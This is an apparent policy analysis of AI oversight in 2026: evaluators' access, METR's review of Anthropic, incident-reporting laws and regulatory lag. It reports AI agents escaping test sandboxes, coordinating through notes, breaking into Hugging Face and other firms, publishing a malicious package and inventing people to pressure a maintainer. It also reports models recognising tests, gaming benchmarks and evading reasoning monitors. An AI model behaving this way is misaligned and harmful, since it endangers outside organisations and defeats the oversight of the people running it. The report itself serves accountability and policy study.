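Developers usually publish a model card or system card with a major release. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its models together. The second, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's report revealed a lot it did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. He assumed that Anthropic had not left out the worst.

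Anthropic disclosed that its filters against chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before it noticed, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company deserves credit for admitting this, but nobody could have learned of the gap from its earlier reports, because its own staff didn't know about it when they wrote them.

A reviewer with access to the underlying material can catch other kinds of mistake. In its first risk report, in February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the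 report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR published this review in May, long after the model's release, so it could not have affected the launch.

### Government testers

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both need a company's permission to test a model before release. The US centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Neither institute needs permission to test a model whose weights are public, and the US centre examined DeepSeek's models in 2025 without such an agreement.

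Neither has the legal power to stop a launch. The US centre's tests may have more influence in practice, since OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 only after the centre had done more testing. But the pressure to wait came from the White House. Among the government bodies, the EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position because it can demand documents and evaluate a model without the company's consent.

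All three bodies are small compared with the leading AI companies. The UK institute has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US centre for fiscal year 2026. The AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on research policy, innovation and other parts of the AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic each employ thousands of people. Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion, roughly 900 times the UK institute's annual budget and 8,000 times the US centre's allocation.

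Testing a model costs far less than training one, so a test body doesn't need to match a developer's spending. But it has to hire people who could work for the developers, and keep up with several companies that release new models every few weeks. Testing the finished model also reveals little about how the company trained it or how its own staff already use it. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them to the public. A pre-release test can therefore come after months of internal use.

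### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators also have to deal with models that suspect they are being tested. In tests the AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend, for instance by sabotaging work or evading monitoring. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do in ordinary use.

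An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a badly aligned model would misbehave in 10% of the tests it mistook for real work. If it never recognised a test, it would have only a 0.5% chance of getting through 50 of them without misbehaving (0.9^50). If it recognised 96% of tests and behaved perfectly in those, it would misbehave in only 0.4% of tests overall, and its chance of getting through all 50 would rise to 82%. A clean result would be strong evidence of safety in the first case but very weak evidence in the second.

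This is the worst case. A model may consider that it is being tested without being convinced, and may behave the same either way, so the 96% figure is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 was hiding anything. But testers usually detect suspicion by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and a model can presumably be suspicious without writing it down.

Other tests have become less informative for different reasons. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training taught the models to game them (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills used in AI research have also become harder to measure, and Anthropic's best task-based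 tests of those skills no longer separate strong models from stronger ones.

Testers can try to make their scenarios more realistic. They can also rely less on scenarios and look at what models have done in the company's real work, which requires access to the company's internal records.

### Private evaluators inside the companies

METR has had more of this access than any other private evaluator whose work is public. From February to March 2026, it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But companies could withdraw without any public announcement, so published reports may disproportionately cover companies that were comfortable with the findings.

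METR has also tested the companies' defences from inside. One of its staff spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities at both companies (recorded in METR's *Updates*) that questioning a finished model would not have revealed.

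The same list includes an August 2026 announcement that METR had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, seven times the US centre's allocation for the year. It also includes a security notice that attackers had stolen a key that gave METR access to public models, and had later probed its systems. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but each outsider who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit how many outsiders have them.

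### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude, mostly for analysing data.

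Anthropic let METR see measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

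Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a gradable result, so the finding may not apply to open-ended work such as choosing which research question to pursue.

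The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR couldn't tell which. It also guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI rather than other causes such as new staff. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them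 about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, when Mythos appeared, and that progress was otherwise unchanged. The benchmark scores and dates for unreleased models made that reading much harder to defend. An outsider could not have drawn the same graph, because the dates on which Anthropic's staff first got each model are internal information.

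METR also reviewed the part of Anthropic's August risk report on automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but criticized how the report described the speed of research. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounts. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

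Anthropic's public wording was defensible, since its best estimate was below a doubling. But a doubling also defined Anthropic's threshold, so readers most needed to know how close the company was. By leaving out its doubts, Anthropic made a narrow margin look comfortable. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published, and outsiders can't tell whether METR's work influenced the decision.

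### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to the assessment, the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

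Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR did not endorse that reasoning and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. If it has found ways to make AI speed up research, publishing them could speed up the whole industry, which people worried about this risk want to avoid. The secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers of the redacted version can't judge how much of the missing material was dangerous and how much was merely valuable. METR's researchers saw all of it and still found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently,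 but they couldn't see it.

A government body bound to keep secrets could have read the full version without helping any competitor. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena that version. The AI Office can already demand documents from Anthropic about the models it sells in Europe.

### Access like an employee's

In September 2026, during METR's investigation, Dario Amodei promised in an essay that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared this with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. OpenAI made a similar promise that month.

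On 18 September Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would be about $200 million a year, more than twice the UK institute's budget. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

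Anthropic said on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biological risk specialist, and mentions early talks with other organisations. Six METR employees got company laptops, desks and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's publications and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

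These terms are much better than the November assessment's, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public. How much better depends on how the company interprets the categories, because many facts about how a model was trained could plausibly count as details of its architecture.

OpenAI has made less visible progress. METR's three-week test of the company's monitoring, published in October, was useful, but a temporary test falls short of a permanent team. Access also depends on whether employees feel free to talk, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that month may have made them more cautious.

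The harshest criticism of Anthropic's plan came before METR's team had moved in. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take back. As evidence of closeness, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

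METR has since said publicly that Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration and that the company redacted the best evidence, which counts against the idea that these ties make METR lenient. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invited METR in and could end the arrangement, though it would have to explain itself publicly. A bank, by contrast, can't dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their conclusions, because the law requires supervision.

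Accenture's independence is a different worry. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it would lose work if its evaluators concluded that a popular model was unsafe to use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

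### Auditors without a standard

METR does not call itself an auditor. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. An auditor checks whether a company followed a stated standard, so an audit is possible only once a standard exists.

Audits are nevertheless about to become common. The signers of the White House accord are due to hire auditors by the end of December 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that in July six House members from both parties proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Accreditation would at least stop a company from choosing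 an unqualified auditor.

Cotra thinks the science is not yet ready for the auditing and verification that people are discussing. Companies don't make standardised claims about loss of control that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model would try to escape human control. Security is more promising to audit, because an auditor can check who has permission to copy a model's weights, or whether the company keeps complete logs of what its agents do, without solving those scientific problems.

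### Deadlines for reporting incidents

When something has already gone wrong, some laws oblige the company to say so. The deadlines differ a good deal.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
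| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office |

The EU code sets the shortest deadlines for harms that could spread fastest. It also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The first report can therefore be incomplete, which makes a two-day deadline realistic even though a company that has just discovered a break-in may not know for weeks which model was responsible.

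A short reporting deadline is little use if the rules don't require the incident to be reported. Under SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU code treats the theft of weights as reportable in itself, which makes more sense because thieves could use the model to hurt people long afterwards.

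Many warning signs would never reach a regulator under California's definition of a reportable incident, because behaviour such as faking a result seldom injures anyone. METR has counted 44 cases of leading companies' agents escaping from tests, faking results or otherwise acting against users' wishes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The public will see even less, because California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to publish only an anonymised summary each year, starting in 2027.

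These reports are also the company's own account of its failure. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models involved and examine their training data. California's and New York's laws don't require developers to allow this.

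## How both systems handled the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outside organisations or people during cybersecurity tests. These safety tests check whether a model has crossed a capability threshold for cyberattack. Testers give the model hard hacking exercises and switch off the filters that would normally stop it, which leaves the test environment as the main protection for everyone else. In all three cases, that protection was not enough.

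### What the agents did

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August traces its case back to 8 May, when an agent in a training run had a task that depended on internet files it could not reach. The agent tried to get out through an internal server that supplied software, and failed. Within days, agents in other runs were leaving each other notes on that server. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access.

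A month later, agents took administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and staff traced the activity to a hacking exercise, but the on-call team advised that it didn't need to stop. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server and blocked the routes it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

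Between 11 and 13 July, the AI agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems, apparently because they inferred that the company might host solutions to their exercises. They took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into customer accounts at two other services, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An unreleased research model did most of this, and agents running GPT-5.6 with reduced safeguards did some.

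OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

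In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

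While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic staff found a case the company's search had missed, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe.

AISI's case was different because the institute had given the agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 took two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

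| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign or first known case | May 2026; staff noticed late that month | January 2026; nobody noticed | 25 July |
| Recognition | 19–20 July | 23–24 July; August for the fourth case | 28 July |
| Containment | Server rebuilt 5–6 July, without success; tests stopped from 19 July | All cybersecurity tests stopped 23 July | 28 July, within about an hour |
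| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July; September for the fourth case | 4 August |
| Official response | California subpoena in September and lawsuit in November; EU information requests by October | Letters from members of Congress in August and September; EU information requests by October | National Cyber Security Centre briefed on 28 July |

### How OpenAI missed the signs

OpenAI took 55 days, from 26 May to 20 July, to understand what its agents had done after the first observed internet access. Hugging Face noticed first and announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 20 July the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

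Some early decisions are understandable. The staff who saw the June alert had an innocent explanation for it, because hacking exercises produce traffic that looks like hacking. The decision to resume testing on 7 July is much harder to defend. By then responders had found an unauthorised account and unauthorised software on the server, and they knew that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or see why it mattered. It concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

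The monitoring also failed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the researchers running the exercise got no warning that the agents were attacking an outside company. OpenAI believes the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company was monitoring its customers' agents more closely than its own most capable model.

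OpenAI moved fast once it understood the problem. It began stopping the exercises about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and published a first account the day after that. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. It also held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, according to a letter Representative Greg Casar later sent to Anthropic.

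### What the companies' own rules covered

Neither company clearly broke a central promise in its safety framework, but this reflects the limits of the frameworks more than the conduct of the companies. The firmest promises concern the safeguards a model must have before release, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model. Nothing suggests that the break-in came close to the threshold for severe harm in OpenAI's legal framework.

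The most important set of rules was OpenAI's plan for responding to AI safety incidents, which had no protocol for escalating signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI is now adding one that will specify which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part and who may decide to pause or end an activity. The last item suggests that in June it was unclear who could make that decision. OpenAI could have ended the exercise at any time, but in Rosenbacke and colleagues' terms it had technical control without institutional control. The people who saw the evidence either did not understand it or did not get it to someone who did.

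OpenAI says its established safety governance bodies reviewed the investigation and the remedies. These include the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but its power to halt a release was little use here because the harm came from a test and nobody was proposing a release. US officials had also focused on release. GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July after their extra testing, and that same day agents running the unreleased model were taking over the machines meant to contain them.

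Anthropic's failure began with a contractor, Irregular. Neither company checked every route to the internet before the tests or watched the logs as the tests ran. Anthropic has since set security requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards. It has also added live monitors that, in its own trials, reliably catch this kind of behaviour. A second kind of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the internet as simulated.

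### A first explanation that did not last

On 30 July Anthropic wrote that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, arguably reasonably, that everything they met was part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

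To test those beliefs, Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and changed the evidence it saw. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that its actions might do harm, but its behavior did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The company's pre-release tests had not shown that the problem was this severe.

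AISI's researchers reached a similar conclusion from their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the exercise as a simulation and found that the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though to a lesser degree. These were also simulations, so the rates may not carry over to real systems. But two organisations found much the same pattern after studying different incidents, which makes Anthropic's second explanation much more credible than its first.

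This matters for any law that relies on incident reports filed quickly. A regulator that received Anthropic's account in the first week would have learned about a networking mistake. The more worrying diagnosis took about six weeks and required full access to the model and a willingness to revise an embarrassing claim.

### What American law required

California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, which caused no known death or injury. For the same reason, the law would not require Anthropic to report its cases.

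A broader definition of a reportable incident would have helped less than it seems, because a reporting deadline can start only when a company discovers the incident. OpenAI told the public within about a day of making the connection, well inside the ordinary deadlines in the new laws. The long delay came before that. A legal duty to monitor agents during tests, or to report attempts to get round network controls, might have forced someone to look properly at the traffic in May.

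The first pressure in Washington came from individual members of Congress, who cannot compel answers without a committee's subpoena. Casar, a Texas Democrat, led a group that wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, and the company replied two weeks later. Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient" in a second letter on 2 September. Anthropic had not released its logs, and had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment over the past year or whether it had told anyone when they did.

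Anthropic answered some of Casar's questions about a week later by publishing its longer investigation. He had asked whether the three cases were the only ones, and they were not. The company also released the Mythos 5 transcript and the results of its follow-up experiments. But it chose what to publish and when, and Casar had no way to enforce the deadline he set.

Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI, a legal research institute, argued at an event in August that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for mandatory reporting, power to investigate serious incidents and more information about how companies use models internally. The administration's main response was the White House accord of September. Its promise about unintended access describes the failure accurately but is not legally binding.

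### The EU inquiry and the research exemption

The European Union's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after all the known break-ins had ended. By 9 October the AI Office had sent developers its first requests for information. According to Constantin, the requests cover outside evaluation, the monitoring of models in use, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Stanciuc reports that the Commission also wanted to know whether the incidents had affected organisations based in the EU. Formal investigations could open in December or slip to January.

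Whether the Commission can win such a case depends partly on a research exemption. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the inquiry raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test.

Article 2(8) of the act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. The activity must still comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions".

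Some lawyers read this to mean that the act does not cover the incidents, because they happened during testing. The plain wording supports that reading, and so does the act's definition of real-world testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, such as a hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their exercises separate from the internet, and an accident that lets an agent out does not obviously turn a simulation into real-world testing.

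On the other reading, the incidents show that the companies failed to assess and reduce their risks properly, even though the failure surfaced in internal research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking made this argument to Bloomberg, according to Stanciuc. Article 55 supports it, because it requires makers of models with systemic risk to deal with risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add very little if events before launch could not count. The act also requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold, which may be well before the model is finished.

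The companies can reasonably reply that the duties in Article 55 fall on a "provider", which the act defines as someone who places a model on the market. A company might have to answer for how it developed a model it later sold, but it is hard to see who would be the provider of a model that nobody will ever sell. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* raises the same doubt about the duty to report serious incidents, which may not cover the research model that did most of the damage.

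The Commission has a better case on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had released it to the public by the time its agents took part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI would have to argue that a copy running without its usual safeguards still counted as a model under development. Anthropic has a stronger position because it describes all four of its cases as evaluations of a kind it regularly runs before release. If the companies' reading prevails, the act will have the least force over models that developers have not released, including the one that caused the most trouble in 2026.

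### Who found the incidents, and who could demand answers

No government discovered any of the company incidents. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, and OpenAI worked out that it was responsible. OpenAI would probably have worked this out even if Hugging Face had detected nothing, since the alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network and led staff to the stolen Hugging Face credentials. Anthropic's cases are more troubling. Anthropic might never have looked for them if OpenAI had not disclosed its own incident. The earliest had gone unnoticed for months, and neither of the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had detected anything.

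California issued its subpoena more than two months after OpenAI's disclosure, and the EU made its requests even later. By then both companies had published detailed accounts, so officials were checking what the companies had already said. Such checks are still worthwhile because a company that is legally required to answer cannot choose which questions to skip.

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to assess evidence, but gave it no power to compel anyone. On 21 September the panel published its first brief, on the OpenAI incident. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' summary of the brief, engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. The panel called the episode an early warning of one route to loss of human control, and cautioned that stopping it does not guarantee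 that people could control more capable systems. That caution seems right, since OpenAI's first attempt to shut the agents out had failed within days.

AISI's record gives mixed support for handing tests to the state. The institute detected its incident in about three days, far faster than either company. It told the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, and published its findings within a week. But AISI had created the conditions for the incident by giving the agents open internet access without telling them what they must not do there. It says correctly that no model escaped its test environment, but this was because the agents already had that access. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

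AISI had a public reason to reconsider its deliberately open test environment before its agents began their unsanctioned actions on 25 July. OpenAI had disclosed its break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests two days later. But OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment, so the relevance to an open one may not have been obvious, and Anthropic did not announce its findings until 30 July. A rule requiring developers to warn other testers immediately could have helped more that week than a report to a regulator.

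AISI answers to ministers and no regulator supervises its tests, so, like the companies, it had faced no legal penalty by then. Even so, it stopped allowing open internet access as standard in its cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

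All three organisations turned to METR, a nonprofit, for independent review. OpenAI invited it along with Redwood Research, and Anthropic gave it an initial eight weeks with access to staff and transcripts. AISI, which tests both companies for the government, said it planned to use the same reviewer.

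## Whether rules keep pace with capabilities

The European Union proposed the AI Act more than five years before it could enforce the rules against makers of general-purpose models. Anthropic released three versions of its top models in five months of 2026. The table compares how fast laws, executive action, company policies and models have changed.

| What changed | From | To | Time | What it takes to undo |
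|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | Power to enforce the general-purpose AI rules, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | Agreement between the European Parliament and the member states |
| California's frontier law | SB 1047 introduced, February 2024 | SB 53 in effect, January 2026 | 23 months | A new state law, or a federal law that overrides it |
| US executive action | Order on voluntary review, 2 June 2026 | Export controls on two models, 12 June 2026 | 10 days | A decision by the Commerce Department |
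| Anthropic's safety policy | First of five versions, February 2026 | Fifth version, July 2026 | About 5 weeks per version | Another version |
| Anthropic's top models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Version 5.2, November 2026, with one update in between | 10 to 12 weeks per release | Withdrawal by the company |
| Best score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 | 8 months | – |
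| Length of software task that models finish half the time | 2019 | 2025 | Doubled about every 7 months | – |

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported that people could solve every task in ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. The November score is for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard setup. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, quotes the task-length figure from METR, which measures how long each task would take a skilled person. At that rate, the tasks would have become about 500 times longer (nine doublings) while the AI Act went from proposal to enforcement, and about ten times longer while California got its law. The true increase may be larger, since METR found that Anthropic's progress has sped up since late 2025.

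Legislators don't need a new law for every model, because a duty to test each new model for dangerous abilities can stay useful for years. A law becomes outdated much faster if it contains a fixed number or rests on the assumption that a model becomes risky only when the public can use it.

A third problem with the AI Act was that the Commission proposed it 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. CSIS recounts that the EU "scrambled" in 2023 to add rules for generative models. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Few of them are likely to matter much by then. The EU has also delayed some of the act's other duties.

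California could move faster once the bill required less of companies. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) dates the proposal to 7 January 2025 and the governor's signature to 29 September, less than nine months later. The failure of SB 1047 and the work that followed its veto took up most of the 23 months in the table.

### Fast rules and slow rules

The fastest rules in the table are also the easiest to reverse. The Commerce Department imposed its controls on Anthropic by letter and lifted the last of them 18 days later. Anthropic can replace its safety policy whenever its leaders and board agree on a new one. Repealing SB 53 would require another vote by the legislature, and amending the AI Act would require a Commission proposal and a negotiation between two lawmaking bodies.

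Most of the difference comes from procedure. Hearings, consultations and votes take months, but they let people object before a rule takes effect and leave a record that a court can examine. In June, nobody outside the government had a chance to object beforehand. Investors and executives told Axios that month that they wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions about access. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)).

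The ten days also overstate the executive's speed. Officials could act that quickly only because Congress had given them a broad power over exports in 2018, for other purposes. They took longer when they had to design something new. For example, they finished the framework for voluntary review of frontier models about four months after Mythos was announced. A government that wants to act within days therefore needs a suitable law already in place.

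### Models at work before release

Companies often use models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and METR found in early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. Pistillo cites both figures.

A rule that applies only at release never requires anyone to assess a model that isn't released. In August 2026 Anthropic described an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos. Staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company had no plans to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release.

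Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* why a company's internal use of an AI model can be riskier than public use. Staff may work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. The company may let a model change its code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. It can also keep retraining the model, because no customers depend on a stable version, so test results from January may be largely out of date by March.

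Internal use carries much less risk of a stranger asking for help with a weapon, because the users are known employees. The remaining risks are mainly loss of control, theft and misuse by insiders, and the filters companies add before a release do little to reduce them.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers a model's development and use as well as its release. Signers promise to run lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points such as a given amount of computing power or wider access for users. They also promise to proceed at each stage only if they judge the risks acceptable.

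Signers do not have to give the AI Office a detailed report on a model until it goes on the market, and they can take up to 15 more business days if the office thinks they are acting in good faith. Kwon and Casper point out that if a model never goes on the market, the office mainly receives the company's framework, which describes its processes only in general terms. The office can ask for more, but only if it knows the model exists. The report on a released model may help a little here, because it must outline how the company plans to develop that model over the next six months, including with other AI models.

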